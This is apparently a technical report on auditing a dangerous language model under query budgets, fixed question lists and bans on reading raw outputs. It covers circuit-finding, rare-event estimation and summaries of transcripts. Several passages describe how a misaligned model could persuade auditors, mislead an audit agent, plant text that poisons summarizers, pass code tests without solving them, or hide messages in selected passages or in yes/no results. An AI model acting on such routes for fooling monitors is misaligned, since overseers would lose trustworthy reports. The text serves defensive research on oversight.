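| Method | Adaptive? | GPT-2 Small, naming | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, naming | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
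|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | No | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | No | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching | No | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same, with gradients at several points | No | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Mask learned over many runs | Yes | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Too much memory |

The adaptive method learns which connections to keep by adjusting a mask after each run, and it never clearly beats the best fixed method. Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it was so slow, and partly because testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

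*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective strategies in the follow-up competition included combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. A team could do both with saved results if its list included enough prompts.

The estimates are still unreliable. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares them with exact patching for the five most important components in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Zhang and Wang correct for this with a second derivative, which measures how the slope changes. On the naming task in Llama-3.1 8B, a five-step correction cut the error from 20% to 3.5%.

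The correction can make the error worse. On the naming task in Pythia-410M, a small open model, a single-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while a five-step correction lowered it to 18%. A team that could look at the results would notice and switch, but one that has to fix its list of questions in advance should ask for five steps from the start.

Zhang and Wang also flag the components whose estimates look suspect and correct only those, which in one test gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computing time. Choosing what to correct based on the estimates is adaptive, so a team under the ban would have to correct every component. This would take about three and a half times as much computing time but lose no accuracy.

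Once researchers have chosen a task, the prompts and a score, they can find a circuit about as well with a fixed list of questions as with an adaptive search, but making those choices is harder than finding the circuit.

### Fewer false findings

Statisticians have long wanted questions fixed in advance for their own reasons. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues pointed out that standard methods assume the analyst chose the procedure before looking at the data. But most analysts look first, form a hypothesis and then test it on the same data.

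Suppose a team has 100 transcripts, half of them deceptive, and 1,000 features unrelated to deception. Each feature is on or off at random, so it matches the deception labels on about 50 transcripts. By luck, about 28 of the features will match on 60 or more. If the team keeps those 28 and classifies transcripts by their majority vote, the vote will be right on roughly 90% of the same 100 transcripts but only half of new ones.

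Interpretability is especially prone to this kind of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. Researchers who try several settings and report the circuit that makes most sense may be reporting a chance result.

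*The Generic Holdout* gives rough figures for how many questions an analyst can safely ask of n data points. The number grows exponentially with n if she fixes them all beforehand, but is only about n if each depends on the earlier answers. The method of Dwork and colleagues raises the second figure to about n². It hides part of the data behind a program, which checks each finding the analyst proposes against the hidden part. If the two agree closely, the program confirms her figure. If they don't, it returns the figure from the hidden data with random noise added. She learns so little about the hidden data each time that she can't easily fit her next idea to its quirks.

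A ban on adaptive querying does not bring these benefits by itself. The team with the 28 features never sent the model a second query. It made all its mistakes while analyzing saved activations, which the ban does not restrict. To get the benefits, the team would also have to write down its analysis plan beforehand, or set aside half of the transcripts, unread, until it had settled on a claim.

The ban can even make false findings harder to catch. Medical researchers often can't get more patients, but anyone with access to a model can run it on new text in seconds. A researcher who suspects that a feature tracks deception can normally write 100 new examples and check whether the pattern holds. Under the ban she can't, so a coincidence she would have ruled out within an hour may end up in the report. The statistical argument for fixed lists is therefore weaker here than in medicine. The security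 argument, that a model should not be able to steer its own investigation, doesn't depend on the statistical one.

### What follow-up is for

According to Conmy and colleagues, researchers usually find a circuit by picking a behaviour, prompts and a score, deciding how finely to divide the model, and then patching. ACDC automates only the patching. Researchers repeat these steps with slightly different prompts or a finer division until the explanation satisfies them.

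Early choices can determine whether an experiment works. On two tiny models built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from contrast prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. A team with a single batch would have had to include both versions without knowing that it needed to. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies why language models make mistakes in closing parentheses, began with fast approximations such as attribution patching. The resulting circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour reasonably well, so it switched to exact patching, a change the ban would have ruled out.

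Teams can reduce the risk of leaving out a test they later need by requesting every variant at once. Four sets of contrast prompts, two ways of replacing activations and three levels of detail make 24 combinations. Attribution patching can still cover these with little compute, but exact patching of 32,000 connections would take 768,000 tests, each repeated for every prompt.

Using a method that requires fewer choices also reduces the chance of a mistake. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that needs no contrast prompts. It collects gradients from several paraphrases of each prompt and keeps the directions they share, on the theory that these reflect the task and the rest reflect the wording. On 12 tasks in two small models, it did about as well as attribution patching or better.

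Ordinary bugs are easier to handle because a team can rehearse the whole study on a harmless model and submit the list once the code works. A rehearsal won't reveal surprises that only the dangerous model contains. If an odd feature activates on prompt 40, the team can search the other 9,999 prompts for more examples. That may be enough if the feature represents something common, but probably not if it responds to a rare trigger. A fixed list is therefore much better for testing a hypothesis the team already has than for finding new ones.

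### A few rounds, or a rule

A developer could allow a second list of questions after the team has seen the results of the first. Research on group testing suggests that this would recover most of the efficiency lost by fixing every question in advance. For finding 100 culprits among a million components, the formulas in *On a Hypergraph Approach to Multistage Group Testing Problems* give roughly 3,800 tests with two rounds, compared with at least 14,000 with one round and 2,000 with unlimited rounds. In a common two-round design, the first round produces a shortlist and the second tests each component on it individually.

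Circuit research can be divided in the same way. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all components with attribution patching, then patching the top-ranked ones exactly. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch components that the estimates wrongly placed near the bottom. To check for those, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate how large any missed effect could still be. Both kinds of test can go into one second-round list, since neither depends on the other's results.

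*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) describes a method that fits the same two rounds and gets more accuracy from the second. On a single prompt, many of the estimates err in the same direction. The method therefore measures a small sample exactly and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. It uses the remaining computing time for exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time on the largest estimates alone. The gradient pass determines which components to measure, so reviewers would need to approve only one further list.

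Limiting the number of rounds does not limit how much the first results influence the next questions. If a model has planted something misleading in round one, the researchers could write their entire second list of questions around it. Under a stricter arrangement, the team states beforehand how the results will determine the next step, and software carries this out. Clinical trials do something similar when the protocol specifies which interim result will stop the trial.

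The halving search has 1,023 possible tests, of which only 10 will run, so reviewers can read all of them before the first one starts. ACDC is also this kind of decision rule, but it has 32,000 connections to keep or remove, so there are far too many possible paths to list. Reviewers would have to approve the program instead of the individual queries, which is easier to accept when every query uses the same harmless prompts and only the patches vary.

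Nobody seems to have tried either arrangement on a model under real restrictions. A decision rule breaks the strict ban, since the model's answers still determine what happens next. But those answers could only select among tests that the rule already allowed, and the model would have no researcher to persuade during the study.

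## Working with a small number of queries

A list fixed in advance can still contain millions of questions. A query budget limits its length, which is the biggest problem when a team has to show that a model almost never does something.

Suppose a behaviour appears in each trial with probability p. The chance that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

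(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without the behaviour, researchers can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials. If the behaviour turns up once among those 300,000, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 100,000.

The bound applies only to the situation tested in the trials. Asking one question 300,000 times gives no bound for other questions, and the bound means little if the model recognises the test and behaves better during it.

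Small samples can make a model look much safer than it is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The comparison took more than 15 million answers, so it could not be run on a tight query budget.

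### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Prompts can differ in their probability of causing misbehaviour even when every sampled answer is harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these probabilities to predict misbehaviour across far more prompts than were tested.

They found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the set of prompts gets larger. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

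−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts the tenth-highest probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁸ and the highest is 10⁻⁶. Going from the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000 has shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The formula predicts that each further tenfold increase will shrink it by another quarter. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 1 in 32,000, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 2,400.

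Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among up to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the sampled prompts instead of only the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

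The number of queries this takes depends on what counts as misbehaviour. Measuring the probability of one particular harmful sentence takes a single fixed-text run per prompt. But a model can word the same harmful instructions in many ways, and to count all of them, Jones and colleagues had to sample at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, which is at least a million answers.

The forecast also assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their requests to the model. A planted trigger would probably defeat the method, because prompts without the trigger may show no rising trend to extrapolate.

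### Sampling from a worse model

Another way to estimate a rare event is to make it common and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Researchers alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample k answers x from the altered version, and calculate

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, p is the probability the original model assigns to the answer, and q is the probability the altered version assigns to it. Suppose the altered version produces 200 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, so the 200 add up to 0.1, and the estimated rate for the original is 0.1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

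Angell and colleagues used steering to build the altered version and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Each sample also needs a fixed-text run of the original model to find p, so 500 samples take about 1,000 queries, plus those used to choose how strongly to steer.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the weights instead. Their method uses gradients to train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and limits this training whenever the ratios p/q start to vary too much. It doesn't need an example of the event to start. They tested it on more than 300 events with known probabilities, such as the appearance of particular tokens. Some of these probabilities were as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events, the method was over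 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation for training the copy. Once they had trained a copy of GPT-2, 128 samples usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

The largest model in these tests had 2.6 billion parameters, and the events with the clearest results were much simpler than a plan to sabotage a company. The estimate is also likely to be too low if the altered model misses one of the ways the original can misbehave. A more basic objection for a dangerous model is that the method creates a version that misbehaves more and then generates text from it. A developer worried only about copying might accept that, but one who fears the output should not.

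A team that has to sample the original model can choose which prompts to test repeatedly. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes testing every prompt a few times, then using the remaining queries on those that seem most likely to produce hidden failures. The second round depends on the results of the first, so this method conflicts with a ban on adaptive querying.

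### Estimating without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to calculate how often a network behaves in a certain way without running it on any samples. For example, suppose a single neuron multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and replaces negative sums with zero. If the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A textbook formula then gives the neuron's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 2.

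Later layers are harder because the outputs of the first layer no longer follow a bell curve. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe each layer's activations by their averages, how they vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far they depart from a bell curve. Their program calculates these numbers for each layer from those of the previous layer, until it reaches the output. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but gives a more accurate estimate in wide networks.

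They tested this on networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. The best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and between 10 and 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the versions that tracked the most numbers did worse than sampling. The advantage was greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the program estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no such event, and so give an estimate of zero.

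All of this depends on the weights being random. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), training can make particular departures from the bell curve much more important, and the program would need to be told which ones to track. Even very small trained networks are still too hard. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of them, and ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters. Before turning to simpler networks, ARC tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs of language models from their internals, which beat naive sampling according to the talk *Low probability estimation*.

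*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, June 2026) describes a plan for trained models, which is to record each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights, then give that record to the estimator as advice. One reason is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing except what it outputs for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, an estimator that saw only the final weights would fail. A developer who hopes to use such methods later would therefore need to keep records during training, before any restriction begins.

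In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He says anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple type of maths problem, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. An outside critique, *ARC's research agenda*, counts the paper on random networks as the one concrete result so far. ARC is now running a contest for better estimators, also using random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, its partner in the contest, describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and says current methods break down as networks get deeper.

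If these methods worked, developers would get a numerical estimate of the risk but might not understand the network any better. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* accepts that the explanation of a network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, since only an algorithm has to read it. For now, a team with a trained language model and a small budget can't use these methods.

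### What each method consumes

Most interpretability methods need far fewer queries than a search for rare behaviour, but the number varies greatly between methods. The first four rows of the table are calculations for plausible studies. The fifth comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The last is for an autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4's activations in 2024.

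| Study | Runs | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on 1,000 statements of 20 tokens | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Attribution patching on 100 pairs of 50-token prompts | 200 forward, 100 backward | 15,000 |
| Exact patching of every layer and position on the same pairs, in an 80-layer model | about 400,000 | 20 million |
| Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000, with 500-token answers | 300,000 | 150 million |
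| Scoring every virtual weight in a 2.9-million-parameter model | about 524,000 | 537 million |
| Sparse autoencoder with 16 million features | 40 million, at 1,000 tokens each | 40 billion |

With 1,000 queries, a team could train a probe or use attribution patching, but it could do exact patching on only a few layers and prompts, and it could not train a large autoencoder. This is another reason to use probes when researchers already know which property they are looking for. Training an autoencoder is hard to justify unless many studies would use the same one.

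Researchers can also get around a budget that counts only queries by making each query longer. With one document per query, processing 40 billion tokens takes 40 million queries if each document has 1,000 tokens, but only 400,000 if each has 100,000. A developer who wants to limit the total amount of work also has to cap the length of inputs and outputs.

### Saving the activations

The queries needed to train an autoencoder are easier to justify if the developer saves the activations, because later studies can use them without another query. One team can train a probe for deception, another can train an autoencoder, and a third can search for activations that resemble a suspicious one.

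Storage is the main expense. For a billion tokens at one layer with 8,192 activations per token, each stored as a two-byte number, the sum is

1,000,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 16.4 terabytes

Saving one layer's activations at a billion token positions takes about 16.4 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Saving all 80 layers of a large model would take about 1.3 petabytes, and saving one layer of the same width for the 40 billion tokens used to train OpenAI's autoencoder would take about 655 terabytes. A random 1% of the billion positions takes 164 gigabytes per layer and still contains ten million examples, which is plenty for probes. But a 1% sample would break up the sequences, so nobody could later follow a line of reasoning from token to token.

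Saving gradients as well as activations makes the archive more useful. If a team does this for 1,000 prompts with the same layout, it can use attribution patching to estimate the effect of swapping activations between any two of them. The 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes cover 999,000 ordered pairs. The team has to choose the score it will measure, such as the gap between "Yes" and "No", before computing the gradients, because each gradient is specific to one score.

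Stored data can't show what happens after a new intervention. If a researcher changes an activation in layer 20, the saved values from layer 21 onwards no longer apply, because they come from a run without the change. She would have to run that part of the model again. The archive also has no data on texts that weren't run through the model. A team with few queries should therefore use most of its early ones on a wide variety of texts, and keep the rest for interventions that test causes.

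An archive also needs the same protection as the model. If the query budget exists to prevent copying, a disk holding activations and output probabilities for a billion tokens undermines it, because someone could use that data to train an imitation.

### Editing weights on a budget

Two studies from November 2026 measured how much a language model can achieve with another model's weights and a limited number of runs. Kundu used Claude Opus 5.5 to repeat an experiment that Takehi and colleagues had done with GPT-6 Astra. Kundu gave Claude the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and asked it to make the model better at mathematics, as measured by MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Claude could analyse and edit the weights but could not run or train the model. It could only request practice tests, which returned the scores of the original and edited versions, samples of their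 answers, and average activations for each layer.

| Budget | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| 10 passes | 51.4% | 12.3% |
| 25 passes | 55.2% | 14.1% |
| 50 passes | 58.1% | 48.1% |

In Kundu's version, a "pass" is a run over 64 problems, not a single forward pass. Both the original and the edited model answer every problem, using up to 32,768 tokens per answer. One pass can therefore involve 128 queries and about 4.2 million generated tokens, and 50 passes can involve 6,400 queries and 210 million tokens. There was only one search per budget, so the table doesn't establish how results improve with more passes.

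The gain was so large because Qwen already had the ability. The original model hit the token limit on 93% of its attempts, mostly by repeating sentences that began with "Wait". Every answer it finished was correct. At every budget, Claude noticed the loops in its first practice test. It then made "Wait" less likely, made the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely, and scaled down all the output scores, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. With 50 passes, it changed only 6,144 of about 752 million weights. The temperature change alone accounted for about a third of the gain on MATH-500. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Claude found no edit that helped.

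Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried the idea more widely in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*. They had Astra run 16 searches on seven benchmarks and two models, with 50 requests per search. As before, one request could contain many prompts and several answers to each. In six of the searches, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm that any edit helped.

On the 0.8-billion-parameter model, the best edits added 29 points in mathematics and 37 in following instructions. On the 9-billion-parameter version, the edits that Astra kept added between 1.5 and 3 points. The larger model had less room to improve on some tests, such as MATH-500, where it scored 97.7% before any editing. Luck also mattered, as three separate searches for a mathematics edit to the small model gained 29, 5 and 27 points.

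Finding a promising edit often took very little data. Hu and colleagues report that the edit for following instructions used a direction from a single recorded text, and two edits to the larger model used directions from four pairs of texts. Astra discarded both edits to the larger model after further testing. Confirming that an edit works takes more data because small tests are noisy. On 64 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% will often score 6 points too high or too low by chance, so the test can't reliably detect a real gain of 3 points. In one search on the larger model, an edit gained 30 points on the practice questions but lost 0.35 points on the final test.

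The searches also relied heavily on reusing data. Each could run up to 300 analyses, six times its number of requests, on the weights and the returned results without running the model again.

These results should worry developers who hope a query budget will stop others from unlocking a model's abilities. Someone who can edit the weights may need only a few hundred practice problems to remove a fault that was limiting the model. The budget protects better against someone adding abilities the model lacks, which neither study achieved.

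### Practising on a weaker model

A team would need the fewest queries if it developed its tools on a weaker, related model and used the dangerous one only for final measurements. Code and prompts carry over easily, but the best choice of method may not. In Mueller and colleagues' circuit-finding benchmark, exact patching scored almost perfectly on GPT-2 Small and badly on Qwen, so a team that had practised only on GPT-2 would have chosen the wrong method for Qwen.

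Probes and features are harder to transfer between models. A probe needs one weight per activation. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 1,024 activations per token in its residual stream and the 9-billion-parameter version has 4,096, so a probe from one doesn't fit the other. Researchers could run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix that predicts the small model's activations from the large one's. Each prediction would be a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, so tens of thousands of tokens might be enough to fit the matrix. That would take perhaps a hundred queries to the dangerous model.

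A good fit on ordinary text would not prove that the probe still measures the same thing. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use the similarity of two models' internal representations to give conditions under which the models share an interpretation. They also give an algorithm for estimating this in transformers. A team could use it to check whether two models process everyday sentences alike, but the result would be less informative about deception or weapons design if the comparison texts rarely cover those topics.

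Hu and colleagues edited two related models of different sizes, but did not test whether an edit that worked on one would work on the other. The edits they found look quite different. To improve instruction-following, Astra altered the output of one attention head in the small model and a single column of an MLP matrix in the large one. This difference is weak evidence against transfer, since three searches on the same small model also produced different edits.

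Earlier snapshots of the dangerous model are a safer choice than a smaller related model. They have the same width and share most of its training, so a probe trained on a snapshot can be used on the dangerous model without mapping activations between the two. The activation readers that Anthropic builds from early snapshots also seem to transfer to related versions.

Whichever model a team practises on, it can check a probe with a few hundred queries before relying on it. If the probe classifies 300 new labelled texts from the dangerous model without a mistake, the 3/n rule puts its error rate on such texts below 1%. Suitable texts are harder to find for whatever is new in the dangerous model. If the practice model never learned to plan a cyberattack, it has no feature for that planning, and the team will have to query the dangerous model to look for one.

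## Keeping people from reading raw outputs

Even a team with unlimited queries may be barred from reading the model's outputs and allowed to see only what programs report about them. This barely affects many interpretability methods, because they don't require anyone to read the model's text. A probe returns a number, for example, and a patch returns a change in a score. Audits lose far more, because their most convincing evidence has often been a transcript that someone read.

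### Persuasion and hazardous content

Text can change the mind of whoever reads it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. Participants' judgments of whether a partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false.

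Covert persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found no evidence that the effects measured in studies have appeared outside them, although every political campaign and intelligence agency could use the technology.

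None of these experiments closely resembles an audit. An auditor knows that the model may be trying to influence her, which should help her resist. But the covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when its topic came up, whereas nearly everything an auditor reads bears on whether people should trust the model, and she may read for weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors among the people a misaligned system might try to sway. A ban on reading raw outputs therefore seems a reasonable precaution against a model much more capable than the ones in these experiments, but hard to justify for an ordinary one.

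Even when it works, a ban on reading raw outputs blocks persuasion along with manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Under the ban, nobody would find out if the model correctly pointed out that a test question has two right answers.

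Hazardous technical content is a separate problem from persuasion. Sound judgement does not prevent someone who reads a working method for making a pathogen more contagious from learning it. A specialist who already knows the method learns nothing new by reading it, but she is as open to persuasion as anyone else. Paraphrasing may make a text unpersuasive but leave the key step of the method in it.

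### Scores and classifiers

The safest substitute for reading outputs is a score that ordinary code computes, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right. The team can also ask for counts of the wrong answers that were, for example, empty, refusals or cut off at the length limit, and so recover some of what it would have learned from reading them.

An automatic score is only as accurate as its scoring rule. A program that looks for "0.5" marks "1/2" wrong every time, an error that a researcher reading the answers would normally notice within the first few. When the answers are computer code, a program can run tests on them, but a model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem, and the pass rate doesn't show when this has happened. Machine-checked proofs are much less prone to this problem.

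A classifier handles properties that simple code can't detect, such as whether an answer is threatening. It gives each transcript a label, and people might see only how many transcripts got each one. Even a classifier that makes many mistakes can yield a good estimate of the total if the team knows its error rates:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the true share of harmful transcripts and q is the share the classifier flags. The classifier correctly flags a share s of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If it flags 300 of 10,000 transcripts, with s = 90% and f = 2%, then p is about 1.1%, or 114 transcripts. About 102 of the flagged transcripts are harmful, and the other 198 are false alarms.

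The estimate is very sensitive to f. If the classifier really flags 3% of harmless transcripts, all 300 flags could be false alarms. The team therefore has to measure the error rates on text very similar to the model's own, but it can't read the model's text to check the similarity.

### Summaries of many transcripts

A classifier needs someone to say in advance what to look for. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought of in people's conversations with Claude, without staff reading the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

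1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. A program converts the answers into lists of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists, and sorts them into groups.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A language model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, based on a sample.
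5. A final check removes summaries that still contain private information, and the program arranges the rest from broad to narrow.

People see the titles, the summaries and the size of each group. One run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 generated conversations with known topics, and it put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. Summaries can also reveal patterns that don't show up in any single conversation. Anthropic used Clio to help find a network of automated accounts producing spam with Claude, and banned them.

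The system is now called Anthropic Insights, and three outside research groups used it in 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that each group wrote its own questions, Anthropic ran them on roughly 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. A badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

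Anthropic's own staff deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review, so the rule against reading in effect limited follow-up questions too. The groups practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked well there still gave misleading categories on Claude's conversations.

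The 94% offers limited reassurance for an audit because that testing covered only the topics of conversations, not judgements about how the model behaved, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The summaries also tend to exaggerate problems. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong with every one, and can describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", and using classifiers to measure how common a behaviour is.

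Dropping small groups protects users' privacy, but it would also hide a behaviour that appears in 3 of 100,000 transcripts. A developer that summarises its own test transcripts has no users to protect, so it could lower the minimum group size, though a single transcript would then have more influence on what people read.

That influence is a concern. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that text planted in conversations could make a local copy of Clio reveal private content, and that automated checking missed major leaks. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its service, partly because the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling from an enormous volume of traffic. A dangerous model in a restricted study would not face that obstacle because it writes half of every transcript.

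Hazardous details can also survive summarising. Anthropic's staff read every category before the outside groups received it, and altered or removed some that described how users had got around the company's safeguards. The altered or removed categories made up less than 5% of the total in each study.

### Feature labels and the texts behind them

A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, too many for people to label, so researchers often use language models to label them. One model receives the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label, such as "legal language". Another receives the label and some new passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature. A program scores the label by comparing these predictions with the real activations. People then receive the label and its score.

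The score depends heavily on the choice of passages. Suppose the feature responds only to clauses about ending a contract. If a test has five such clauses and five recipes, the label "legal language" leads to ten correct predictions. If passages about wills and traffic law replace the recipes, only five predictions are correct, which is no better than guessing. Balasubramanian and Feizi's results suggest that many real labels are too loose or wrong.

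When the passages come from books or web pages, people don't have to rely on the labelling model. The model under study didn't write those passages, so they are not raw output, and a researcher may read the contract clauses herself and correct the label. Texts older than the model are safest, since recent web pages may contain writing by language models, possibly including the one under study.

The model's activations still determine which passages the researcher sees, so the model could in theory use that choice to send her a message. Picking one passage from a million conveys up to about 20 bits. But to do this, the model would need precise control over its activations on texts it only reads, which seems much harder than writing a sentence.

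Text from an activation reader, which describes a model's activations in words, is harder to classify. If the reader is a retrained copy of the dangerous model, as verbalizers usually are, a developer should treat its descriptions as raw output. If the reader comes from an unrelated model, its text is closer to a summary of the dangerous model's activations, but could still include a hazardous detail from them. In both cases, a program can process the text and report only a count. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, their main result was the share of transcripts with such signs, which people could have received without seeing any descriptions.

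### Agents that report a verdict

An agent can also run a whole audit and report only its conclusion. AuditBench's agent submitted only ten short guesses about each model, and all ten were often wrong, even with its best tool. A developer could shorten the report further by making the agent choose from a fixed list of behaviours.

An agent is the automated reader most open to the model's influence, because it holds a long conversation with the model and each reply affects its next question. A program that compares answers with a key applies the same rule whatever the model writes. If the model misleads the agent, people receive a wrong verdict without the quotations that might have made them doubt it.

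### Counting the bits

A developer can cap how much information any of these reports carries. A result with k possible values conveys at most log₂ k bits, so N such results convey at most N log₂ k bits. Ten thousand yes-or-no results carry at most 10,000 bits, however capable the model is.

Ten thousand yes-or-no answers could encode a message of about 1,700 words, since well-compressed English needs roughly one bit per letter. Nobody would see the message in a column of yeses and noes, but an accomplice who knew the code could extract it. Reporting only the total number of yeses prevents this.

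| What people receive | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 yes-or-no results, listed one by one | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10,000 bits |
| A 60-token summary, from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens | 131,072⁶⁰ | 1,020 bits |
| The number of yeses among the 10,000 | 10,001 | 13.3 bits |
| That number as a whole percentage | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| One behaviour from a list of 14 | 14 | 3.8 bits |
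| "Safe" or "unsafe" | 2 | 1 bit |

The bits add up over a study. One 60-token summary a day comes to more than 370,000 bits in a year.

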